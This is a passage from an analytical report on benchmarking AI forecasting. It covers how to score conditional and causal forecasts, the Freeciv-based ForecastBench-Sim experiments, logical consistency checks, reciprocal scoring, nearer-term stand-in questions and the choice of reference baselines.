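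Suppose the laboratory has a 10% chance of pausing, and the probability of a break-in is 60% after a pause and 20% otherwise. The four combinations then have probabilities of 6%, 4%, 18% and 72%. If the laboratory pauses and a break-in follows, the logarithmic score of the joint forecast is

−ln P(A and B) = −ln P(A) − ln P(B|A).

The same split works for the other three combinations, so the joint score always equals the score for the pause forecast plus the score for the break-in forecast given whether there was a pause.

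An informed forecaster knows all these probabilities, while a second forecaster ignores the condition. The overall probability of a break-in is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the second forecaster gives a break-in a 24% chance whether or not the pause happens. Both give the pause a 10% chance.

| What happens | Chance | Penalty on the pause, both forecasters | Penalty on the break-in, informed | Penalty on the break-in, ignoring the condition |
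|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and break-in | 6% | 2.30 | 0.51 | 1.43 |
| Pause, no break-in | 4% | 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Break-in, no pause | 18% | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Neither | 72% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.325 | 0.518 | 0.551 |

Ignoring the condition raises the average joint penalty by about 0.033 nats, from 0.843 to 0.876 (a nat is the unit of a logarithmic score that uses natural logarithms). Readers could easily dismiss this 4% difference. But the conditional forecast is meant for the situation in which the laboratory does pause. In that situation, ignoring the condition raises the expected penalty by 0.29 nats, from 0.67 to 0.97, which is nearly nine times the average increase.

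The method's main limitation is that asking for four combinations doesn't recover any of the cancelled data. The part of the joint score that concerns the break-in is the logarithmic score on the branch that occurred, which the usual method would also give. After 1,000 such questions, only about 100 outcomes show what happens after a pause. Separating the two forecasters by two standard errors takes about 260 questions with the joint score and about 270 with the pause branch alone.

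What the four combinations do add is a forecast of the condition itself, plus a guarantee that the numbers fit together. If they sum to 100%, they imply a single consistent set of values for P(A), P(B) and both conditional probabilities. (Logical consistency tests can look for contradictions when a model gives these values separately.)

When the condition is unlikely, rounding can badly distort a conditional probability calculated from joint probabilities. Suppose P(A) is 1% and P(B|A) is 60%, so that P(A and B) is 0.6% and P(A and not B) is 0.4%. A model that rounds to whole percentages will give 1% and 0%, which implies that P(B|A) is 100%. It is safer to ask for P(B|A) directly, or at least to ask both ways and compare. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to measuring models' beliefs about statements. It gets its main estimate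 by probing the conditional directly, and checks it against a conditional calculated from probing the two statements jointly.

The Brier score is a poor choice for joint forecasts because it doesn't split this way. In the example, ignoring the condition makes each of the four probabilities wrong by 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, so the squared errors sum to only 0.0052. If the condition had a 1% chance and the gap were still 36 percentage points, the sum would be 0.00005. The expected excess loss from scoring only the branch that occurred would be about 0.0013, about 25 times as large.

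Asking for four combinations per pair also multiplies the number of forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked for dataset forecasts at eight time horizons, so each pair of dataset questions needed 32 probabilities, compared with four for a pair of market questions. They counted about 11,250 forecasts in a full round. If questions were split evenly between markets and datasets, 9,000 of these would be for pairs.

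Many of those forecasts probably revealed little about conditional reasoning, because the system paired questions from the same source without requiring any connection between them. When two events are independent, a forecaster can ignore the condition without losing accuracy. Karger and colleagues note that an all-time high for the American stock market has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but a lot to do with whether the United States enters a recession.

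Organisers can measure in advance how strongly A and B are connected. The 0.033 nats in the example is the value of information given by the formula that McCaslin and colleagues used to choose questions. Here the pause is the candidate question and the break-in is the ultimate one. Rough estimates of P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A) from a few forecasters would be enough to discard pairs for which this value is near zero.

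### Reporting conditional skill

A benchmark should report at least three scores for each model: one for the conditions, one for outcomes when the condition came true, and one for outcomes when it didn't. If these were combined, readers would see only the 0.033 nats and miss the 0.29.

To test whether a model uses the condition, organisers can also ask for its unconditional forecast, P(B), and score it on the same outcomes. The model's conditional gain is how much lower its penalty is with P(B|A) than with P(B), among the questions where A came true. The informed forecaster's expected gain is 0.29. A model that overreacts to a pause and forecasts 95% would have an expected penalty of 1.23 and a gain of −0.26, so it would do better by ignoring the condition.

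Comparing a model's conditional score with its score on a separate set of ordinary questions is much less informative. The informed forecaster knows the true probability in both branches, but her expected penalty is 0.67 after a pause and 0.50 otherwise. The difference arises only because a 60% event is harder to predict than a 20% one.

### Conditions that have already come true

Organisers can avoid cancelling forecasts by choosing conditions that came true after a model's training data ended. Suppose the training data ends in April 2027 and the laboratory pauses in May. In June the organisers could turn off the model's search and ask it for the probability of a break-in later that year if the laboratory pauses. Every such forecast will get a score, and the outcome can't leak because it is still in the future.

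Information about the condition can leak into a model's training data, though, because a stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what the data covers. If the data covers the May pause, it may also cover why the laboratory paused, which gives the model an advantage over one that has to account for every possible reason. Organisers can ask the model beforehand whether the event has happened, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the event was missing from the data.

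Hindsight in choosing the questions is probably the bigger danger, because organisers may choose conditions partly by what followed them. Keeping only the conditions that came true does no harm, since P(B|A) concerns exactly those cases. But suppose B is a dramatic event that follows A 60% of the time, and organisers are twice as likely to remember a condition, and so choose it, if such an event followed. Then B will have followed in (2 × 0.6)/(2 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 75% of the cases they choose, and a forecaster who correctly says 60% will look too cautious. Even when the outcome is still open, organisers may choose a condition because recent news has already made the outcome look likely.

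To prevent this, the organisers can write a long list of conditions and outcomes before any of the conditions come true, and later score every pair whose condition did. A model might still guess that the conditions it sees came true, so the test should also include pairs from the list whose conditions didn't, and the organisers would ignore the answers to those.

This method saves time and model costs, but it produces no more evidence about rare conditions than a live test would. If 20 of 400 listed conditions come true, organisers get 20 usable conditions either way. The method also provides no evidence about P(B|not A). Forecasting from a stated fact is not quite the same skill as reasoning about a hypothetical, so some questions are worth asking in both forms ("if the laboratory pauses" and "the laboratory has paused").

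### Forecasts that influence the condition

All of this assumes that forecasts don't affect which branch occurs, but they do when a funder uses them to choose between research programmes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that applies here. One programme has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%, and the funder picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first programme funded and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the first programme and 25% for the second, the funder picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The organisers cancel the false forecast, so it doesn't affect the forecaster's score, and the funder ends up with the worse programme.

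Conditional forecasts are hard to score because a single decision reveals the result of only one option, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, except one that gives everyone the same score, can guarantee honesty regardless of how forecasts influence the condition.

One remedy comes from research on decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and a fixed rule then selects one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes rules that give every option some chance of selection and use that chance in the score. Suppose the funder picks the programme with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Without weights, lying still gets a better expected score, 0.20 against 0.25 for honesty. If the organisers divide each score by the chance of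 the choice that was made, the expected scores become 0.53 for lying and 0.44 for honesty. The weights are exact here because the funder sets the chances. But the funder must sometimes choose the programme that looks worse, and no government will choose its AI laws that way. A benchmark can usually avoid the incentive to lie by keeping forecasts private until the conditions resolve.

Conditional questions have an advantage over ordinary ones when people react to forecasts. If a laboratory pauses because a forecast gives a high probability of a break-in, and the pause prevents the break-in, the forecast is self-defeating. Boeken and colleagues show that in some such cases no unconditional forecast can be correct. Conditional forecasts for "pause" and "no pause" can both be correct, provided they affect break-ins only through the decision to pause.

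### Conditional and causal forecasts

A laboratory may pause because it has discovered something alarming, just as a legislature may pass a rule because danger is already rising. A forecast of 60% after a pause and 20% otherwise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that pausing is dangerous. The table below describes 1,000 possible futures that exactly match the probabilities used so far, but in which pausing helps.

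| What the laboratory discovers beforehand | Break-ins after a pause | Break-ins without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| A serious security flaw | 59 of 90 (66%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| No serious flaw | 1 of 10 (10%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| All futures | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |

A pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a flaw. But 90% of pauses follow the discovery of a flaw, so a pause is evidence of a flaw. If nothing besides the flaw affects both the decision to pause and the risk, we can calculate the risk if someone imposed a pause in every future. There is a flaw in 19% of futures, so the risk would be 0.19 × 66% + 0.81 × 10% = 21%. If nobody ever paused, it would be 0.19 × 80% + 0.81 × 12.5% = 25%.

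The usual notation for the risk under an imposed pause is P(B|do(A)), to distinguish it from P(B|A). An investor who hears about a pause and wants to know what to expect needs P(B|A), which is 60%. A regulator deciding whether to order a pause needs to compare 21% with 25%. A model can give both forecasts correctly, so a benchmark question has to specify which one the model should give.

Experts whom Alexander interviewed suggested building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. A forecaster would add variables such as the state of the economy before an election, give a probability for every combination, and compare combinations that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

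The table above is a small version of this method, with one extra variable. It gives the right answer only because it includes the flaw. The method would fail if the list of variables left out something that affects both the pause and the break-in. It could also fail if the list included something that the pause changes. For example, if pausing works by giving engineers time to improve security, comparing only futures with equally good security would hide the benefit. Most of the 1,024 forecasts would also never get a score, because only one combination comes true for each question.

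A benchmark can score answers to a causal question against real events when someone assigns the condition at random. For example, a developer might give a randomly chosen half of its business customers stricter limits on what AI agents can do, and a benchmark could ask for the rate of unauthorised actions in each half. Because the limits are assigned at random, P(B|A) and P(B|do(A)) are the same. Experiments like this would make good benchmark questions, but they can't cover conditions that nobody will assign at random, such as pauses at leading laboratories.

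### Rerunning a simulated world

In a simulation, organisers can impose any condition they like. Lee, Merrill and Karger's *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, research technologies, collect gold and fight wars. The researchers save each game at turn 60, then continue it to find out what happens. The forecasting model receives only a report on the first 60 turns, with maps and about 300 lines of tables and events, and forecasts the state of the game at seven dates from turn 90 to turn 270.

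The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numeric ones from 11 games. A typical pair is whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and how many it will have. Another 727 questions are about facts already in the reports. The nine models in the main comparison answered these almost perfectly, so they were clearly able to read the reports.

Forecasting was much harder for the models. Mean Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average across the nine models was 0.205 at turn 90, peaked at 0.287 at turn 210 and was still 0.264 at turn 270. For distant turns, the average was worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score.

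Lee and colleagues also altered saved games, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They played on from the altered save, told the models about the change and asked for new forecasts. They measured the gain from this information by scoring both the original and the new forecasts against what happened in the altered game. All nine models gained on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

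These gains show that the models took some account of the change, but perhaps only in obvious ways. On questions about how much gold a civilisation will have, a model could often improve its original forecast by adding 500, without understanding what a civilisation does with extra money.

In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, a meaningless condition to see whether conditional wording alone would affect its forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it scored without a condition. With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the condition made the difference, not the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is a very poor score, and its cause is unclear. Opus may have adjusted its forecasts in the wrong direction, or the change may have altered the outcomes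 of these games so much that its original forecasts would have scored even worse. Scoring the original forecasts against the altered games, as the researchers did for the nine models, would show which explanation is correct.

The games can also show the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. In ordinary play, a civilisation has to discover the republic before adopting it, so republics tend to be technologically advanced and may prosper for that reason. Imposing a republic on a saved game removes this connection. Lee and colleagues plan to cover ordinary conditional forecasts by counting how often events occur together across many games, but they haven't released that part. Until they do, the benchmark can't test whether a model can distinguish P(B|A) from P(B|do(A)).

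Continuing each game many times would make the results much more precise. One continuation gives a single yes or no, so some of the difference between an altered game and the original is luck. Suppose the organisers run 100 continuations of each, and a city falls in 60 continuations of the altered game and 20 of the original. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 13 points. Lee and colleagues propose repeated continuations as future work, using the observed frequency instead of a single outcome.

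The observed frequency is itself slightly wrong, but a formula from Boeken and colleagues corrects for this. If the event happens in a share p̂ of n continuations, an unbiased estimate of the squared error of a forecast f is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If the event occurs in 12 of 20 continuations and the forecast was 24%, the score is 0.130 − 0.013 = 0.117. An ordinary Brier score can't separate the forecaster's error from the event's unpredictability, because each question has only one observed outcome.

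### Does skill at Freeciv carry over?

Alexander writes that people at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying causal forecasts by loading old Freeciv saves and changing exactly one thing. He doesn't name ForecastBench-Sim, but it uses the same method and all three of its authors work at the institute, so he is almost certainly describing this project or its continuation. His account may include newer work, because he also mentions observing the whole distribution of outcomes, which the June release doesn't do, and says a benchmarking experiment on conditional forecasts is due within a few months.

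He accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but defends the method by arguing that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in both. Nobody has tested this directly, and the available evidence concerns ordinary forecasts. Across 30 models, scores on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17, indistinguishable from zero, for those 150 turns ahead.

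*Is Capability a Liability?*, a companion paper by Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), gives better evidence about a specific weakness. The models it tested gave a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. In Freeciv, more capable models forecast more accurately 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately 210 turns ahead (−0.42). The stronger models noticed rapid growth and set the top of their range too high, and then wars or other shocks ended the growth.

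The researchers found the same weakness in several real datasets. With American measles records from 1928 to 1962, the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. It was also negative for COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and episodes of hyperinflation, although the researchers had chosen those three datasets because the trend broke. Influenza, which grows less explosively, didn't show the pattern. The weakness seen in the game therefore also exists outside it, but only for series that grow faster and faster and may then reverse.

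The models in the main real-data tests were given only unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues labelled the numbers as COVID-19 cases and added the country and starting date, the correlation changed from −0.49 to 0.39. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. A weakness that appears in an unfamiliar game may therefore disappear on a familiar subject, but it is difficult to predict when.

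Conditional questions about AI also differ from Freeciv in ways that probably matter more. A change of government in the game is one exact edit to a file, whereas a laboratory can pause in many ways and for many reasons. The game's opponents follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. Rival laboratories would adapt to a pause. There is no useful human baseline yet. Ten people tried 24 of the numeric questions, and their combined forecast scored 0.154 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the available ranges.

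For now, a poor result in Freeciv is more informative than a good one. If a model can't use a precisely described change in a world with fixed rules, there is little reason to trust it with vaguely described changes in the real world. A good result doesn't show that the model can handle those harder cases. Organisers could measure how well the skill transfers by asking the same models to predict the effects found in real randomised experiments whose results aren't public yet. If the models whose Freeciv forecasts improve most when they are told about a change also predict those effects best, there would be much more reason to rely on simulated worlds for causal questions that can't be answered with real-world data.

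## Checking forecasts that cannot be scored yet

Many of the most important questions about AI will not resolve for decades, and questions about what would have followed an AI pause that never happened will never resolve. Organisers can still check whether a model's answers contradict one another, compare them with the forecasts of a skilled group, or score the model on related questions that resolve sooner.

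### Logical consistency

The probabilities of related events have to obey certain rules, so some errors are visible on the day of the forecast. Four rules are especially useful here:

- **Negation.** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **"A and B".** P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B), and it can't be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- **Conditionals.** P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B).
- **Later deadlines.** The probability that A happens by 2040 is at least the probability that it happens by 2035.

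Suppose A is "an AI incident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2040" and B is "the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting advanced AI by 2045". In separate conversations, a model gives P(A) = 3%, P(B|A) = 50% and P(A and B) = 3%. These numbers satisfy the rule for "A and B", provided that P(B) is at least 3%, but they violate the conditional rule, under which P(A and B) should be 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%. With P(A) at 3%, P(A and B) could be 3% only if the treaty were certain given the incident, but the model put that probability at 50%.

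If the model had to bet at its own odds, a trader could profit from the contradiction. The trader sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both happen, for 3 cents. The trader then buys two tickets from the model. The first costs 50 cents, which is refunded if A doesn't happen; if A does happen, the ticket pays $1 if B happens too. The second costs 1.5 cents and pays 50 cents if A happens.

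| What happens | Ticket on A and B | Ticket on B if A | Half ticket on A | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −97 cents | +50 | +48.5 | +1.5 |
| A but not B | +3 | −50 | +48.5 | +1.5 |
| Not A | +3 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. In their version, prices move as the trader buys and sells. Moving a price from f to h earns the trader ln h − ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − h) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, which is the improvement in the logarithmic score from replacing f with h. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If a forecaster gives f to an event and g to its opposite, the measure is

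−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01. The researchers count only scores at or above that level as violations, because models' answers vary slightly each time.

That threshold is too lenient for rare events. In the treaty example, the trader's best strategy is to move the three prices to 3.6%, 59% and 2.1%, which guarantees a profit of only 0.0026. The model would pass even though its P(A and B) is twice what its other two answers imply. The same twofold error would count as a violation only if P(A) were about 11% or more. A model that gives an event 3% and its opposite 94%, which implies 6% for the event, would also pass. For low-probability questions, organisers should also report the ratio between the stated and implied probabilities, which is 2 in both examples.

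The rule for deadlines is also lenient. A model that gives an event a 3% chance within five years and a 3% chance within 25 years obeys it, even though those forecasts imply no risk after the fifth year. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. It uses the formula 1 − (1 − f)^T as a standard for such forecasts, which gives the risk over T periods if each has an independent risk of f. A risk of 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a century, not the 100% people get by adding the yearly risks or the 1% they get by averaging them. With a constant risk, 3% over five years becomes 14% over 25. The risk from AI needn't be constant, so a departure from the formula isn't a logical error, but a model should be able to explain it.

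### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They started with 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A program used these to build groups of logically related questions for ten checks. Another model removed groups whose questions had little relevance to one another or lacked the intended logical relationship. Most forecasters answered the questions in 500 groups per check, with each question in a separate conversation.

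The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage measure, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditionals | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| One event implies another (as with deadlines) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
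| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that the more consistent of two forecasters was also the more accurate about 71% of the time. The forecaster with fewer MMLU errors would be the more accurate about 69% of the time. The combined arbitrage measure was therefore little better than an ordinary exam as an indicator of forecasting skill, and Paleka and colleagues accept that the correlation is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. An alternative measure had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. It treats each forecast as the share of simulated futures in which the event happens, and counts how many standard deviations the answers are from consistency.

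The result for conditionals is the most promising, since it held up fairly well on both sets of questions. But it comes from a small selection of old models, and all the questions resolved within a few months. It is unknown whether the result holds for questions about 2045. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will allow a test over a somewhat longer period.

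A correlation also doesn't mean that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o-mini's answers with the consistent prices a trader would choose. The new answers did better on the checks used to correct them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, report better results with a more elaborate method. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 then researches and forecasts each question separately. Finally, a small Qwen model reads all the forecasts in the group and GPT-5.1's reasons for them, and revises the forecasts. The researchers trained this model to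 reduce its Brier score and its inconsistencies while staying close to the original forecasts.

On 1,587 test questions from May to July 2026, the method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 83% to 90%. The researchers then removed parts of the method and tried simpler alternatives.

| Version | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and alternatives |
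|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Simple average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

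Enforcing consistency doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy, because the version without the penalty did just as well. Most of the benefit apparently came from reading the reasons behind several forecasts. Even the simple average of ten forecasts wasn't significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21). The study shows that a developer can remove most inconsistencies without losing accuracy, which is useful to anyone acting on the forecasts. It didn't test the conditional rule.

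Consistency alone does not identify the right answer, as an example from Yuan and colleagues shows. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. For the three kinds of rule in the study, moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts can never increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities obey the same rules, but it can make the forecast that matters less accurate.

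A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Always answering 50% passes the negation check, although it fails the conditional one (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5). More realistically, a model might put the risk of the AI incident at 0.3%, the chance of a treaty after it at 50%, and the chance of both at 0.15%. If the true risk of the incident is 3%, the model's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and no consistency check will reveal the error.

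### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring measures forecasts against other people's judgement. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, so their best answer is whatever they expect that median to be. If they expect the other team to work hard and be unbiased, this should also be their best estimate of the truth.

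The incentive depends on those expectations. The researchers imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could win by all answering zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious work, and expects serious work to lead others to the same answer. The method can also fail if friends on opposite teams collude, or if a forecaster ignores valuable evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen.

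To test the method on questions whose answers would soon be known, the researchers asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned participants to compete for prizes based on Brier accuracy, to compete for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to receive prizes by lottery. On the main measure, the median standardised error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery (lower is better), and the first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

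This is good evidence that the method motivates people to forecast well over a few weeks, but a benchmark needs a score that distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that scores based on predicting the crowd do this almost as well as scores based on actual results. However, that evidence comes from human forecasters and relies on a fairly accurate crowd.

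For a second study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies, including mask mandates and school closures, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast of total deaths was 280,000 for 2020, when the country reported almost 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when it had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. If the other team's median was close to these forecasts, reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who forecast the true numbers.

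The same has already happened with AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI experts gave it 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Suppose a model had forecast 30% in 2022. Its reciprocal penalty against the superforecasters would have been (0.30 − 0.023)² = 0.077, compared with zero for a model that copied them. But the model that forecast 30% would have had the better Brier score, 0.49 compared with 0.95.

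Shared errors are an even greater problem if the comparison group consists of language models, because the models learn from much of the same text. In the extreme case, two copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly. Suppose two forecasters' errors average zero and have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The expected squared difference between their forecasts is then 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, this is a fifth of what it would be if their errors were independent, even though the forecasts are no more accurate.

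Organisers can estimate the correlation from resolved questions before deciding how much weight to give the models' agreement on unresolved ones. A human panel is a safer standard, and its forecasts should stay secret until the models have answered. Old tournaments are unsuitable because a model may have learned their published medians in training. Organisers should also name the panel, since groups can disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

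### Nearer questions as stand-ins

A benchmark can also score questions that resolve sooner in place of the distant one. Unlike the other two methods, this tests forecasts against real events. The value-of-information formula used with conditional trees can help find earlier questions that are relevant to the distant one, but organisers also need to know whether accuracy on the earlier questions predicts accuracy on later ones.

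There is little good evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found past exercises hard to learn from, partly because many forecasts were too vague to judge. In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about the near and distant future, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those 38 and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Listening only to the most accurate short-range forecasters therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement about long-range risks. The result doesn't show whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, because nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right.

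The tournament also shows that a stand-in can reward the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A model could do well on such questions by predicting little change, but that approach would be a poor guide to the long-range effects of AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a first comparison of accuracy over three years and over eight.

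The study by Tetlock and colleagues is more direct because its forecasts date from 1988 and 1997, so by 2022 the researchers could check those for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range. If a group of forecasters shows real skill on a topic over five years, that is therefore some reason to trust its 25-year forecasts more, at least on that topic.

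But the researchers report that their study had small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. They also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly. Even with these subjects, single events could change the results. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

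In game experiments by Merrill and colleagues, more capable language models forecast better at short range but worse at long range. Organisers should at least check for such a reversal by scoring the same models on the same AI topics over one, six and eighteen months. If the ranking changes as the period grows, they shouldn't extend it to 2040.

Organisers can also use a stand-in to test whether a model's forecasts change in line with its earlier conditional forecasts. Suppose a model puts a distant risk at 10%, with conditional forecasts of 30% if a nearer event happens and 5% if it doesn't. If the event happens and the model's new estimate is only 12%, either other news has offset it or the earlier conditional forecast was unreliable. To tell these explanations apart, organisers could rerun the unchanged model on the original prompt, adding only the news of the event. This wouldn't show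 that 30% is correct.

### Publishing the results separately

It is tempting to combine all of this into one number, but doing so can make dishonesty profitable. If a benchmark gives a weight of 1 − w to the Brier score and w to the squared distance from a panel's median m, a forecaster who believes p gets the best expected score by reporting

f = (1 − w)p + wm.

If the panel had a weight of 20%, a forecaster who believed the probability in the Olympiad example was 30% should have reported 24%. A bonus for consistency causes a different problem. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse, so with a large enough bonus the less accurate version would have ranked higher.

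In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing accuracy scores with measures such as reciprocal scoring when outcomes aren't available. A benchmark can publish these measures next to its accuracy score. For consistency checks, it should report how often forecasts break each rule and by how much, with rare events in a separate row, so that users know which sets of forecasts they can't accept as they stand. It should give the reciprocal score a plain label, such as "distance from the median of 20 superforecasters", because a large distance could mean that the model is wrong or that its forecast reflects something the panel missed. Scores on nearer-term questions measure accuracy and can count towards the main result, but only for the period they cover. The benchmark should label a score for 18-month forecasts as such, even if the organisers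 chose the questions for their bearing on 2045.

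## Choosing what to compare the models with

A model's score means little without a reference forecast for the same questions. Such forecasts can come from six practical sources, and beating each one shows something different.

| Reference | Where it comes from | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The frequency of similar events in earlier data | It can tell which cases are more likely than usual |
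| Trend extrapolation | A fixed rule that extends a data series | It can anticipate when growth will speed up or slow down |
| Market price | A prediction market at the forecast deadline | It has information or judgement that traders lack |
| Public median | A survey of educated non-specialists | It clears a low bar |
| Superforecaster median | A panel of skilled generalists | It could stand in for such a panel on similar questions |
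| Expert median | A panel of specialists | It could improve on the advice governments already get |

The two statistical references are surprisingly hard to beat. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individuals forecast less accurately than simple rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute still found only weak evidence that these medians beat an assumption of no change, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. The public's average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, at about the third percentile.

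A trend line predicts a single number, so organisers have to add a margin of error to get a probability. Suppose a line through a test's past results predicts a top score of 72% next June, and the errors of similar lines have had a standard deviation of 10 points. A score of 90% or higher would be at least 1.8 standard deviations above the line, which has a probability of about 3.6% if the errors are normally distributed. Organisers should publish their method in advance, because the choice between a straight line and a curve could determine whether a model beats the trend forecast.

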